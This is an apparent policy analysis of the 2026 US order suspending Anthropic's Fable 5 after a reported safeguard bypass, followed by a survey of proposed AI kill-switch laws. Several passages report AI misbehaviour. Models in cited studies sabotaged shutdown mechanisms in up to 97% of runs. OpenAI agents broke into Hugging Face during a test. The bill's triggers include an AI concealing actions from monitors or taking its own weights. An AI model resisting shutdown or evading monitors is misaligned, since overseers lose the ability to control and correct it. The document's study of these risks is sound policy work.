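David Sacks, the White House's former AI czar, who still co-chaired the president's council of science advisers, gave the fullest public version of the government's case. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises what he wrote the day after the order. He said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had broken through the barrier between the consumer model and the hacking abilities of Mythos. By his account, the administration asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. The administration then acted "reluctantly", and wanted to lift the restriction once the fault was fixed. Sacks presented this as what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government, so at least some of it is second-hand.

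Lutnick gave a different reason. According to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, his letter warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the order before a House committee, saying it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). When a member asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he said that was the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models.

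Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), issued on the night of the order, said the company had received only verbal evidence of one narrow bypass, which had exposed a few minor, known software flaws. It said Anthropic had checked that other public models could find them too. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify a number of flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Several weaker models could find the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

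The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic could have heard a description of the bypass on Friday morning, decided it was minor and kept the model running. An official would have seen that as a refusal. The accounts do disagree about how serious the bypass was and how much officials showed the company before acting.

### Export law as an off-switch

Lutnick used what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular product. The requirement takes effect at once. Normally, a department publishes a draft of a new rule, invites comments and applies the final version to everyone. As the law professor Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the Commerce Department had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

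Rozenshtein thought the legal authority for the order was plausible. American export law covers technical information as well as goods, and it treats giving controlled information to a foreigner in the United States as an export. A model's weights fit this description fairly well. But users of Fable 5 never receive the weights, which stay on Anthropic's servers, so a control on the weights alone would have reached only the company's foreign staff. The department could also argue that some of the model's answers are controlled information because they help people carry out cyberattacks. That would support blocking those answers, but it would support blocking all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters did not work, which was in dispute.

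*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identified more problems after the legal grounds became known. The department had said in three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely is not an export. A bill to bring remote access under export control was still before Congress, which suggests that legislators thought the department lacked that power.

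Each of the two grounds that Lutnick cited also seems to cover only part of what he did. The first, a statute on emerging technologies, allows the Commerce Secretary to impose interim controls by telling someone that a licence is required, but only on technology that several agencies have identified through a joint process with a period for public comment. Kessler told the committee that no interagency review had taken place and that none was necessary. The second, a regulation about military intelligence users in particular countries, requires no such process, but it is hard to see how it applies to a Canadian paralegal. Mayer Brown thought the public record gave some support for a risk from foreign military intelligence, but found no precedent for requiring a licence for every foreigner on that basis.

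Rozenshtein mainly criticized the letter as "standardless" because nobody reading it could tell how serious a bypass must be before the government would withdraw a model, or what a company must do to get the model back. Amodei had argued that month that the government should be able to block dangerous models, with safeguards against arbitrary decisions. The two sides therefore agreed that the government should have this power, and Congress has since received bills that would grant it.

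### Timing and milder means

Fable 5 had been public for three days when the order came, so if the bypass was dangerous, people could already have been misusing it. That makes the timing easier to justify than it is for most preventive action, but officials have not said publicly what they expected to happen before Monday. Anthropic kept control of the model and could have switched it off just as easily after the weekend. A later order could not have undone an attack in the meantime, or stopped a rival developer from training its own model on answers it had already collected. Either risk would have made the weekend a last window for action, but only if there was evidence that somebody was about to do one of these things.

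Officials also gave different accounts of when the danger would end, and a government that cannot say what would end an emergency probably hasn't worked out what the emergency is. Sacks said the order could be lifted once Anthropic fixed the bypass. An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks. Lutnick's letter applied "until further notice", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

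The administration deserves some credit for trying a milder measure first, asking Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, though asking for a complete withdrawal is not much milder than ordering one. The company might have avoided the order by pausing Fable 5 for a weekend while its engineers studied the report, but 90 minutes is very little time to withdraw a product over a threat nobody has described.

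Several narrower measures were available. Lutnick could have left Mythos 5 alone, since a hole in Fable 5's safeguards was no reason to cut off approved organisations that already had a version with fewer safeguards. He could have exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, as he did two weeks later, since the company might need some of them to repair the fault. He could also have ordered the company to send every request about computer security to a weaker model until it had repaired the fault. Anthropic now does this with requests that its filters block. Such an order would have been less certain to work, because Amazon had got past the filters that recognise these requests, but it would have left the lawyers and accountants with their service.

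The restriction on foreigners was also a poor fit for the danger. An American criminal could have used the bypass as easily as a foreign spy, and if Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, the order would have left Fable 5 running, unrepaired, for Americans in the United States. Officials had asked for a complete shutdown at 1 pm, and by 5:21 pm they had found a law that produced one.

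### Harm to users

Anthropic said that hundreds of millions of people had access to the model. Most of them lost little, because they could go back to an older one, but some lost much more. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June and called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). A plaintiff has good reason to describe its losses in strong terms, but a small firm that has built its product on one model can fail in three weeks.

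The order also took tools away from people who protect computer systems. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reports that more than a hundred technology and security executives, including some from Google and Adobe, asked the administration to lift it. They argued that defenders needed the best models to find and repair flaws before attackers found them. This harm is unusual because it is the same kind the order was supposed to prevent. If the order kept a hospital's security team from finding a serious flaw during that fortnight, it made the hospital less safe.

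None of these users was liable. Anthropic had less reason than they did to complain about its losses, because it had released the model knowing that people would likely find bypasses, and had said so. But a source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and that nobody had objected.

### What the evidence supported

The case for suspending Fable 5 depends mainly on what the bypass let people do that they could not already do. In the earlier example, the feared harm was 1,000 units and the measure itself did 50 units of harm. If the bypass opened up hacking abilities that no other public model had, suspension might avert half of the feared harm, and the threshold probability is again 10%. If attackers could get the same help from a rival's model, suspension might avert only 2%, or 20 units, and would do more harm than it prevented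 even if the attacks were certain.

Most of the public evidence supports Anthropic on this point. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with its contents. She said the researchers had asked the kind of question that defenders ask every day. She is an outsider, though she got the report from Anthropic. The company also says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the body Kessler named as responsible for assessing the risk thought well of the safeguards the order treated as inadequate. But this is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view, and the bypass could still have been serious even if the safeguards were strong overall.

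The government can reasonably reply that a hole outsiders find within two or three days suggests there are others, and the next might be worse. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington research organisation CNAS, notes that the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute had also found a bypass of Fable 5 within hours, and within days had extended it to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent. In April, the same institute had bypassed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 more thoroughly, in six hours, and the government did not withdraw that model. An administration official told Axios that other models did not reach Mythos's level of danger. That distinction is sensible, because weak safeguards matter more on a more dangerous model, but it doesn't show that Amazon had defeated Fable 5's safeguards rather than found a minor weakness in them.

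Officials could have tested the claim quickly. Anthropic said on the night of the order that it had already compared Fable 5 with GPT-5.5, and Axios reports that the company made the same argument to officials that Friday, after hearing that they would impose the controls. Government testers could have repeated the comparison over the weekend. Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* gives the best defence of acting first, arguing that it is more cautious to stop the possible export and settle the technical merits later. The order on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, and this argument is fair for the first two or three but gets weaker every day after that.

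Anthropic spent part of that time training a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests. If the bypass was as trivial as Anthropic maintains, the government's mistake is still inconveniencing the company's customers.

### The quarrel with the Pentagon

Anthropic was already fighting the administration in court when the order came, so it is fair to ask whether the order was biased. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded in March by labelling it a "supply chain risk", a designation generally reserved for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) reports that Anthropic brought two lawsuits. A federal judge put the designation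 on hold in one, and an appeals court refused to grant a stay in the other. After the June order, Hegseth wrote that every passing day proved he had been right to throw the company out of his building.

His satisfaction doesn't show why another cabinet member acted. Sacks denied any connection with the earlier disputes. The complaint came from Amazon, which had billions of dollars invested in Anthropic, though it also sells its own AI models. The government was also cautious about OpenAI, which held back the full release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and gave it first to a small group of vetted partners, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. OpenAI agreed to a request before launch, while Anthropic declined one after launch, which could explain the difference in treatment without any grudge.

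Anthropic was not impartial about its own product either. It had filed the first papers for a stock-market listing on 1 June, and withdrawing its best public model within the week would have been embarrassing. Locke's point about judging in one's own cause applies to both sides. Their bias is a strong reason to want someone else to have examined the evidence, though it does not prove that the order was wrong.

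Kessler's testimony raises a different worry about motive. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to show the government their models before release. When a member of Congress asked how the government could make the next company cooperate, Kessler said that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread. If officials also use emergency orders to frighten other companies into joining a voluntary scheme, those companies are subject to a licensing system that Congress has not enacted.

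### Reversal and review

The order does best on reversibility, since Anthropic could restore Fable 5 within a day of getting permission. Lutnick relaxed the order in stages as talks continued, which is how a suspension should work. Customers regained access but did not recover the business they had lost.

There was almost no independent review. The department that had imposed the order decided when to end it, after private negotiations with a company that badly needed its product back. In those weeks Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to help test them and a large amount of computing power. Some of this extended work already under way, and much of it may be good policy. But an outsider cannot tell which promises were needed to repair the fault and which Anthropic made only to get the model back.

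The courts would have had difficulty helping. The U.S. Code exempts most export-control decisions from the general statute people use to challenge federal agencies. A customer or company can still argue, as Legion LegalTech did, that an official exceeded the powers Congress gave him, but that is much harder than showing that he weighed the evidence badly. The order also ended a week after Legion sued, so a judge had little left to block.

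In its *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), dated 18 June, the Office of Rep. Liccardo asked for every legal authority behind the order, the factual basis for finding an unacceptable risk, and the technical evaluation. Such letters can embarrass a department, but they can't overturn its decision or compensate anybody.

### The facts that would decide it

On the published evidence, the order was probably not justified in the form it took. It was reversible, and the officials may well have been sincere, but they used a broader measure than the reported danger required and kept it in place after they had time to check the evidence. If the bypass gave access to Mythos's hacking abilities, switching off Fable 5 for everyone until Anthropic had a repair would have been reasonable, even though it harmed Legion's business. Cutting off Mythos 5 would still need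 a separate reason.

Semafor reported, according to Tom's Hardware, that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic responded that officials had not raised this in their talks about the bypass. If the suspicion was well founded, it would explain Lutnick's reference to foreign military intelligence and make the argument about Amazon's report partly irrelevant.

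| Unpublished evidence | Who holds it | It would support the order if | It would count against the order if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's report, with an independent test on weaker models | Amazon, the government and Anthropic | Fable 5 did something that weaker models could not | Weaker models did the same |
| The government's technical assessment, with its date | The Commerce Department | Testers found a serious danger before the letter went out | The assessment came later, or found little danger |
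| Notes and messages from 11 and 12 June | Both sides | Officials explained the fault and Anthropic would not address it | Officials demanded withdrawal without explaining why |
| Intelligence on Chinese access to Mythos | The government | A hostile group was using or copying the model | The suspicion was vague or concerned an older leak |
| Records of how people used Fable 5 from 9 to 12 June | Anthropic | Somebody used the bypass to prepare an attack | Only researchers used it |

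Amazon's report would settle the most questions. The government had good reason to keep it secret in June, because publishing it might have taught others the technique. That reason is much weaker now that Anthropic's filter blocks the technique. In any case, an independent laboratory could run the comparison and publish only the result. The intelligence about China is harder to release, but a judge with a security clearance could read it.

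Anthropic said in June that it kept customers' data from Fable 5 for 30 days so that it could investigate bypasses. Unless someone told it to keep the usage records from those first days longer, the best evidence of whether anyone misused the model could have been deleted by mid-July, around the time Kessler was answering questions in Congress.

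## Laws that would let governments shut down AI systems

Howard Lutnick used an export-control letter in June 2026 because no American law on AI let any official halt a model already in use. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found only seven with binding requirements about stopping a system. None fully explained how the people involved should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve, or when the system may run again. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill requiring developers to be capable of a "full shutdown", but the governor vetoed it.

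Perez thinks a law on stopping has to answer four questions.

- What can people physically stop, at which point, how fast, and with what side effects?
- Who may stop it, and over whose objection?
- What evidence is enough?
- Whose knowledge counts in making the decision or disputing it?

He considers the last question the central issue in the June dispute, because Anthropic and the government each thought their own judgement of the model's safety should prevail.

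Perez studied how often anyone stops a harmful system, using about 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI. Two language models from rival companies coded each case separately, under a protocol he fixed in advance. They recorded what stopped the system and who did it or, if nothing stopped it, whether anything could have. In about 80% of the 1,213 cases he kept for analysis, or roughly 970, nobody stopped the system.

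With deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, somebody could often have intervened but had no clear authority to do so. The technical means to intervene were mostly missing for vehicles, robots and autonomous agents. A law that only lets an official order a robot stopped would therefore do little if nobody can carry out the order.

The 80% figure may be too high. The database collects harms, so it will mostly miss systems that somebody switched off before they hurt anyone. News reports can also leave out stops. If they mention only two stops in three, the true share of cases with a stop is 30% rather than 20%. Using two language models guards against errors that only one of them makes, but both will make the same mistake if they read the same incomplete report.

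### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would create the authority and the technical means to shut down AI systems, but only the largest commercial ones. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The bill covers a system if its training used more than $100 million of computing power and the company offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If that phrase means the particular model, a new model would not be covered until at least the following January, however dangerous it was. The Homeland Security secretary could correct this, because the bill allows the secretary to update the definitions every year.

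A covered company would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the whole system down. The secretary could order it to act after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred, which could be any of four events.

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
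- The system conceals a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- Its developer or operator loses control of it, which the bill defines as the system pursuing a goal that they did not intend. Examples include changing its own safety restrictions and getting access to its own weights without permission.

Only the trigger based on deaths and damage requires anyone to have been hurt. That is sensible, because if a system hides its actions from its monitors, officials have a specific reason to worry about that system, and they usually lack that kind of evidence.

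However, the definition of losing control is much too broad. A programming assistant that deletes a failing test to make its code appear to work has arguably pursued a goal nobody intended, but this is a nuisance rather than an emergency. An official looking for a pretext could probably find a covered incident at any large AI company in any week.

The definition of an incident is also too narrow in places. It excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", in which researchers deliberately provoke a system to find its faults. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach at Hugging Face began inside such a test, with an unreleased OpenAI model. The government could reply that the test stopped being structured once the agents reached the open internet, since the bill defines red-teaming as taking place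 in a controlled environment. But it would be odd if the bill covered the incident that prompted it only because of that argument.

The June order would have been hard to justify under the bill too. Nobody had reported deaths or large losses from the bypass of Fable 5's safeguards, and a model that answers a cleverly worded question is not really pursuing a goal of its own.

### What an order could require

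An order would have to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. It could include any action that companies must be able to take, from suspending one account to shutting down the system. When writing the rules on what companies must be able to do, the secretary would also have to consider a graduated set of measures. The mildest are slowing the model down or giving it less computing power, followed by disabling one of its capabilities, and then suspension and shutdown. The set also includes moving customers to a backup or an earlier version.

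That covers part of what necessity and proportionality require. Officials must compare the order with the incident under the bill, but not with milder orders that might have worked, so the bill has no clear equivalent of Lazar's test. An official could satisfy the wording by showing that the incident was grave, even if suspending 50 accounts would have ended it.

The company would have to preserve the model's weights and its telemetry, the automatic records of what the system was doing. So although the bill's title refers to a kill-switch, an order would shut the system down without destroying it. The company would also have to tell operators and users, as far as practicable, how the order affected them.

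A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day, so if most of that came from one model, paying the fine might cost it less than obeying. The secretary could also ask the attorney general to sue for an injunction, which would be much harder to ignore.

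The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, with the order remaining in force. The secretary would have five days to decide, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

The first of these reviews is quick but not independent, because the official who issued the order would decide whether it was a mistake. The court's review would be independent, but the bill sets no deadline for it. In the earlier example of a 200-day suspension, a reliable review after ten days lowered the threshold probability from 40% to about 3%. If the court took 100 days instead, the threshold would be 25%. A company could ask the court to suspend the order in the meantime, but judges are usually reluctant to do that when the government cites national security.

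The bill sets no expiry date for an order and doesn't explain what a company must do to get its model back, which was Rozenshtein's main complaint about Lutnick's letter. It provides no compensation for a mistaken order. Only the company may use the review procedure, so a customer like Legion LegalTech would have to find another way to challenge an order in court. The secretary must report to Congress on each order, but the bill sets no deadline for it.

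### Dangers that allow no second chance

Under the bill, the secretary must find that an incident "has occurred" before giving an order, so the order can prevent serious harm only if a dangerous system gives some warning first. Some systems will. An agent that tampers with its monitors on Monday, for example, may not be able to do serious harm until Friday. But if the first visible sign is a released pathogen or a crippled power grid, the order will come too late to prevent it. If only half of dangerous systems give a warning that somebody notices, the law can't prevent the harm from the other half, however well the shutdown mechanism works.

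That share may fall as systems improve. Perez repeats an argument by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith that a more capable system is better at judging which attempts to gain power people would detect, and may make only the attempts they would miss. A decline in reported incidents would then not be evidence that the danger had fallen. The trigger for concealment has the same weakness, because officials can act only on concealment they discover.

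Requiring an incident still has an advantage, because a judge can check whether a system disabled its monitor much more easily than whether it is likely to do so next month. Nobody has yet shown much skill at predicting what a particular AI system will do. It is reasonable to require an incident before a shutdown lasting months, but not before a three-day pause while engineers look at an alarming test result.

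The bill requires companies to be able to take graduated measures when there is "evidence of a credible risk" of an incident. That standard would be a better trigger for short pauses, but the bill doesn't apply it to the secretary's orders. Lieu and Moran would close most of the gap if they added it to the emergency power for mild measures that lapse within days unless a judge extends them.

A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, would allow the government to act before anyone has died. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would let the Commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model, even an unreleased one, that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". But the word "imminent" raises the same problem as the case of the captive and the guard, because the last chance to stop thieves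 from copying a model's weights may pass months before they can use them. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent checks on AI companies, welcomed the bill but wanted the government to have tools for getting companies to fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent.

Another approach is to review AI models before they are released. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a bill that Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced on 10 November. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a powerful model before releasing it. The agency would have 30 days to evaluate the model, with a possible 30-day extension, and developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before release. If the government missed the deadline, the company could release the model.

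Review before release is better suited than any emergency power to preventing harm that can't be undone, because there is still time for the company to respond to the evidence. But it might delay every model, including harmless ones, by a month or two. It also does little about what a model does inside the company before release, which is where the trouble at Hugging Face started.

### Prospects in Congress

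In late November the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu told Bloomberg Government that Congress could pass it before the session ends on 3 January, but if it doesn't, he will have to reintroduce it. He would then have more influence, because House Democrats have elected him chair of their caucus, the party's fourth-highest post in the House, according to Broadband Breakfast.

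The Democrats' election victories also help. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the new majorities at at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Moran will co-chair a new cross-party caucus on AI safety and innovation, with more than two dozen members. But most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, and President Trump can veto any that pass. In his executive order of June 2026, he explicitly declined to authorise compulsory licensing of new models. Crowell & Moring conclude that the scope and timing of any law are uncertain.

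It is also unclear which bill would advance first. Lori Trahan, the Democrat who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, is rewriting it and may proceed without her Republican co-author. A narrow shutdown power could become part of a larger law, which would give lawmakers a chance to combine the FRONTIER Act's forward-looking trigger with the Kill Switch Act's duty to preserve the model weights.

### Britain and the European Union

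In Britain, *Alex Sobel's amendment* to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let regulations give a minister "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems running in them, in an AI security or operational emergency. Eleven MPs supported the proposal from Sobel, a Labour MP, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*.

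Data-centre operators would have to install the equipment needed to carry out a shutdown and practise using it. The government would give them as much notice as possible so that they could challenge a shutdown decision in the High Court. An operator could resume after an incident only once it had taken steps to reduce the risk and started monitoring for new incidents. The American bill doesn't require drills or set conditions for resuming.

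In September, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed a similar power in the House of Lords, and the government rejected it. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", and that blocking models in Britain would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere. This is true, and it is a reason not to rely on the power, but somebody should still be able to order an operator to disconnect a hostile agent running in a British data centre.

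On 19 October the government tabled its own amendment. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the aim is to learn how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent more of them, and further regulations and consultation will follow.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require the provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

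The Commission can require a provider to reduce a risk before an accident happens, once an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a danger on a European scale. The provider normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts. In urgent cases the Commission may act first and hear the provider as soon as possible afterwards, much as Chicago did with the poultry. The provider can then challenge the measure in the European Union's courts, which may suspend it but do not do so automatically.

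These rules were written to supervise a market, so withdrawing a model from Europe would not stop it running in Texas. The Act also exempts research and testing before release, though not testing in real-world conditions. Lawyers could therefore dispute whether the Act covers a test that escapes onto the internet, much as they could under the American bill.

The Act separately requires high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, to have a "stop" button or something similar. Perez objects that the Act does not settle who may order a suspension, on what evidence, or when the system may resume. His objection applies more to the button requirement than to the rules for general-purpose models, where the Act at least names the Commission as the body that may order a suspension.

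| | AI Kill Switch Act | Sobel's amendment | EU powers over general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Homeland Security secretary | A British minister | European Commission |
| Who must act | The company offering the model | The data centre | The model's provider |
| Trigger | An incident that has occurred | An AI security or operational emergency | A breach of the rules, or a serious and substantiated concern |
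| Challenge | The secretary, then an appeals court | High Court | The Commission, then the EU courts |
| Conditions for resuming | None stated | Reduce the risk and monitor | Commitments that the Commission can make binding |
| Status | In committee | Rejected by the government | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |

### Who else might use the switch

One worry about a compulsory shutdown switch is that criminals or foreign spies could take it over. Perez describes Triton, malware that investigators found in a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017. It was designed to reprogram the controllers meant to bring the plant to a safe state. He also reports a test in which an AI agent shut itself down and deleted its files because a stranger had changed his display name to match its owner's.

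The American bill adds little to the risk of hijacking, because it gives the government no direct control over anyone's computers. The secretary would send an order, and employees would check that it was genuine before carrying it out. AI companies can already turn off their own services, so a hijacker could already target those controls. The British amendment adds more risk, since it would put new shutdown equipment in data centres. Requiring two people in different places to confirm a shutdown would reduce the risk but delay the shutdown by a few minutes.

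The government might also misuse the power. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, told Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that officials are far more likely to misuse it than to stop an intrusion with it. Foreigners have a further reason to worry. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, supports a British switch, but argues in ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that reliance on foreign technology already gives other countries an effective switch over British infrastructure. Boost has a commercial interest in this argument because his company sells an alternative to foreign technology, but the June order did cut off users around the world who had no vote in American elections.

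Supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act can reply that the American government has already shown it can withdraw a model under export-control law, which has vaguer criteria and hardly any review. A law with specific triggers and a right of appeal would be an improvement, but only if officials had to use it. The Act doesn't prevent the Commerce Department from sending another export-control letter when it finds the new conditions inconvenient.

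Thierer also expects a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the legal minimum and stop competing to do better. Any safety rule could have that effect, and the objection is stronger against a detailed code than against a requirement that companies be able to shut a system down. His point about speed is better. Hugging Face had expelled the intruders before OpenAI knew they were its own agents, and the bill would give a company 15 days to report an incident. A government order is useful mainly when a company refuses to act, and it cannot replace an immediate response by the company's own engineers.

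### Copies, and systems that resist

A company cannot shut down copies of a model that other people run from weights it has published or that thieves have taken. How much this matters depends on the harm. If thousands of petty criminals are using a model to write fraudulent emails, stopping 90% of its use prevents roughly 90% of the damage. But stopping 90% of the copies may achieve very little if the danger is that a single copy will design a weapon.

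In the earlier example, the threshold was 50% for a measure that averted only 10% of the feared harm. It falls to about 6% for an order that averts 90%.

A copy of an AI system still needs computers to run on, which is the best argument for Sobel's approach. Perez likewise recommends an emergency power over the infrastructure, and would also require companies to be able to stop a system at several points. Neither proposal would reach a small model on someone's own machine, and other shutdown laws probably wouldn't either.

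A system might also resist being shut down. Perez describes more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish their task, even when researchers had explicitly told them to allow the shutdown. In a set of more realistic and harmless situations, models resisted shutdown only about 16% of the time, which is still too high a failure rate for a safety device.

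Perez answers that a model only produces output. An ordinary program turns that output into actions, and whatever the model writes, people can stop the program by cancelling its passwords or cutting its connection. This works as long as the agent cannot alter those controls, so a law should require companies to show that it can't. The American bill requires a "technical capability" but no drills, so a company could easily discover in an emergency that its switch had stopped working after an earlier update.

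### When stopping is the dangerous part

A sudden shutdown can hurt people who depend on the system. At a chemical plant, cutting the power to a reactor full of hot, pressurised material can cause the explosion it was meant to prevent, so trained operators shut the plant down in a fixed order. American law requires that when a court halts dangerous work, people be able to stop it "in a safe and orderly manner". An AI system that schedules operating theatres or balances a power grid may also need an orderly shutdown.

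Suppose a faulty agent is doing 4 units of harm an hour. Switching it off at once would do 60 units of harm to the hospitals that rely on it. Moving the hospitals to an older system first would take six hours and do 5 units of harm, and the agent would do another 24 in that time. The orderly shutdown is better because it does 29 units of harm in total, compared with 60. If the agent were doing more than about 9 units of harm an hour, switching it off at once would be better.

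Few officials will know these figures in an emergency unless somebody has worked them out beforehand. The American bill would require the secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, but the emergency clause does not mention it. Perez wants fallbacks that do not depend on AI, because people can lose something they need even when a shutdown succeeds. In one of his scenarios, an agent diverts electricity from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. The plants take days to recover, even though halting the agent takes only a moment.
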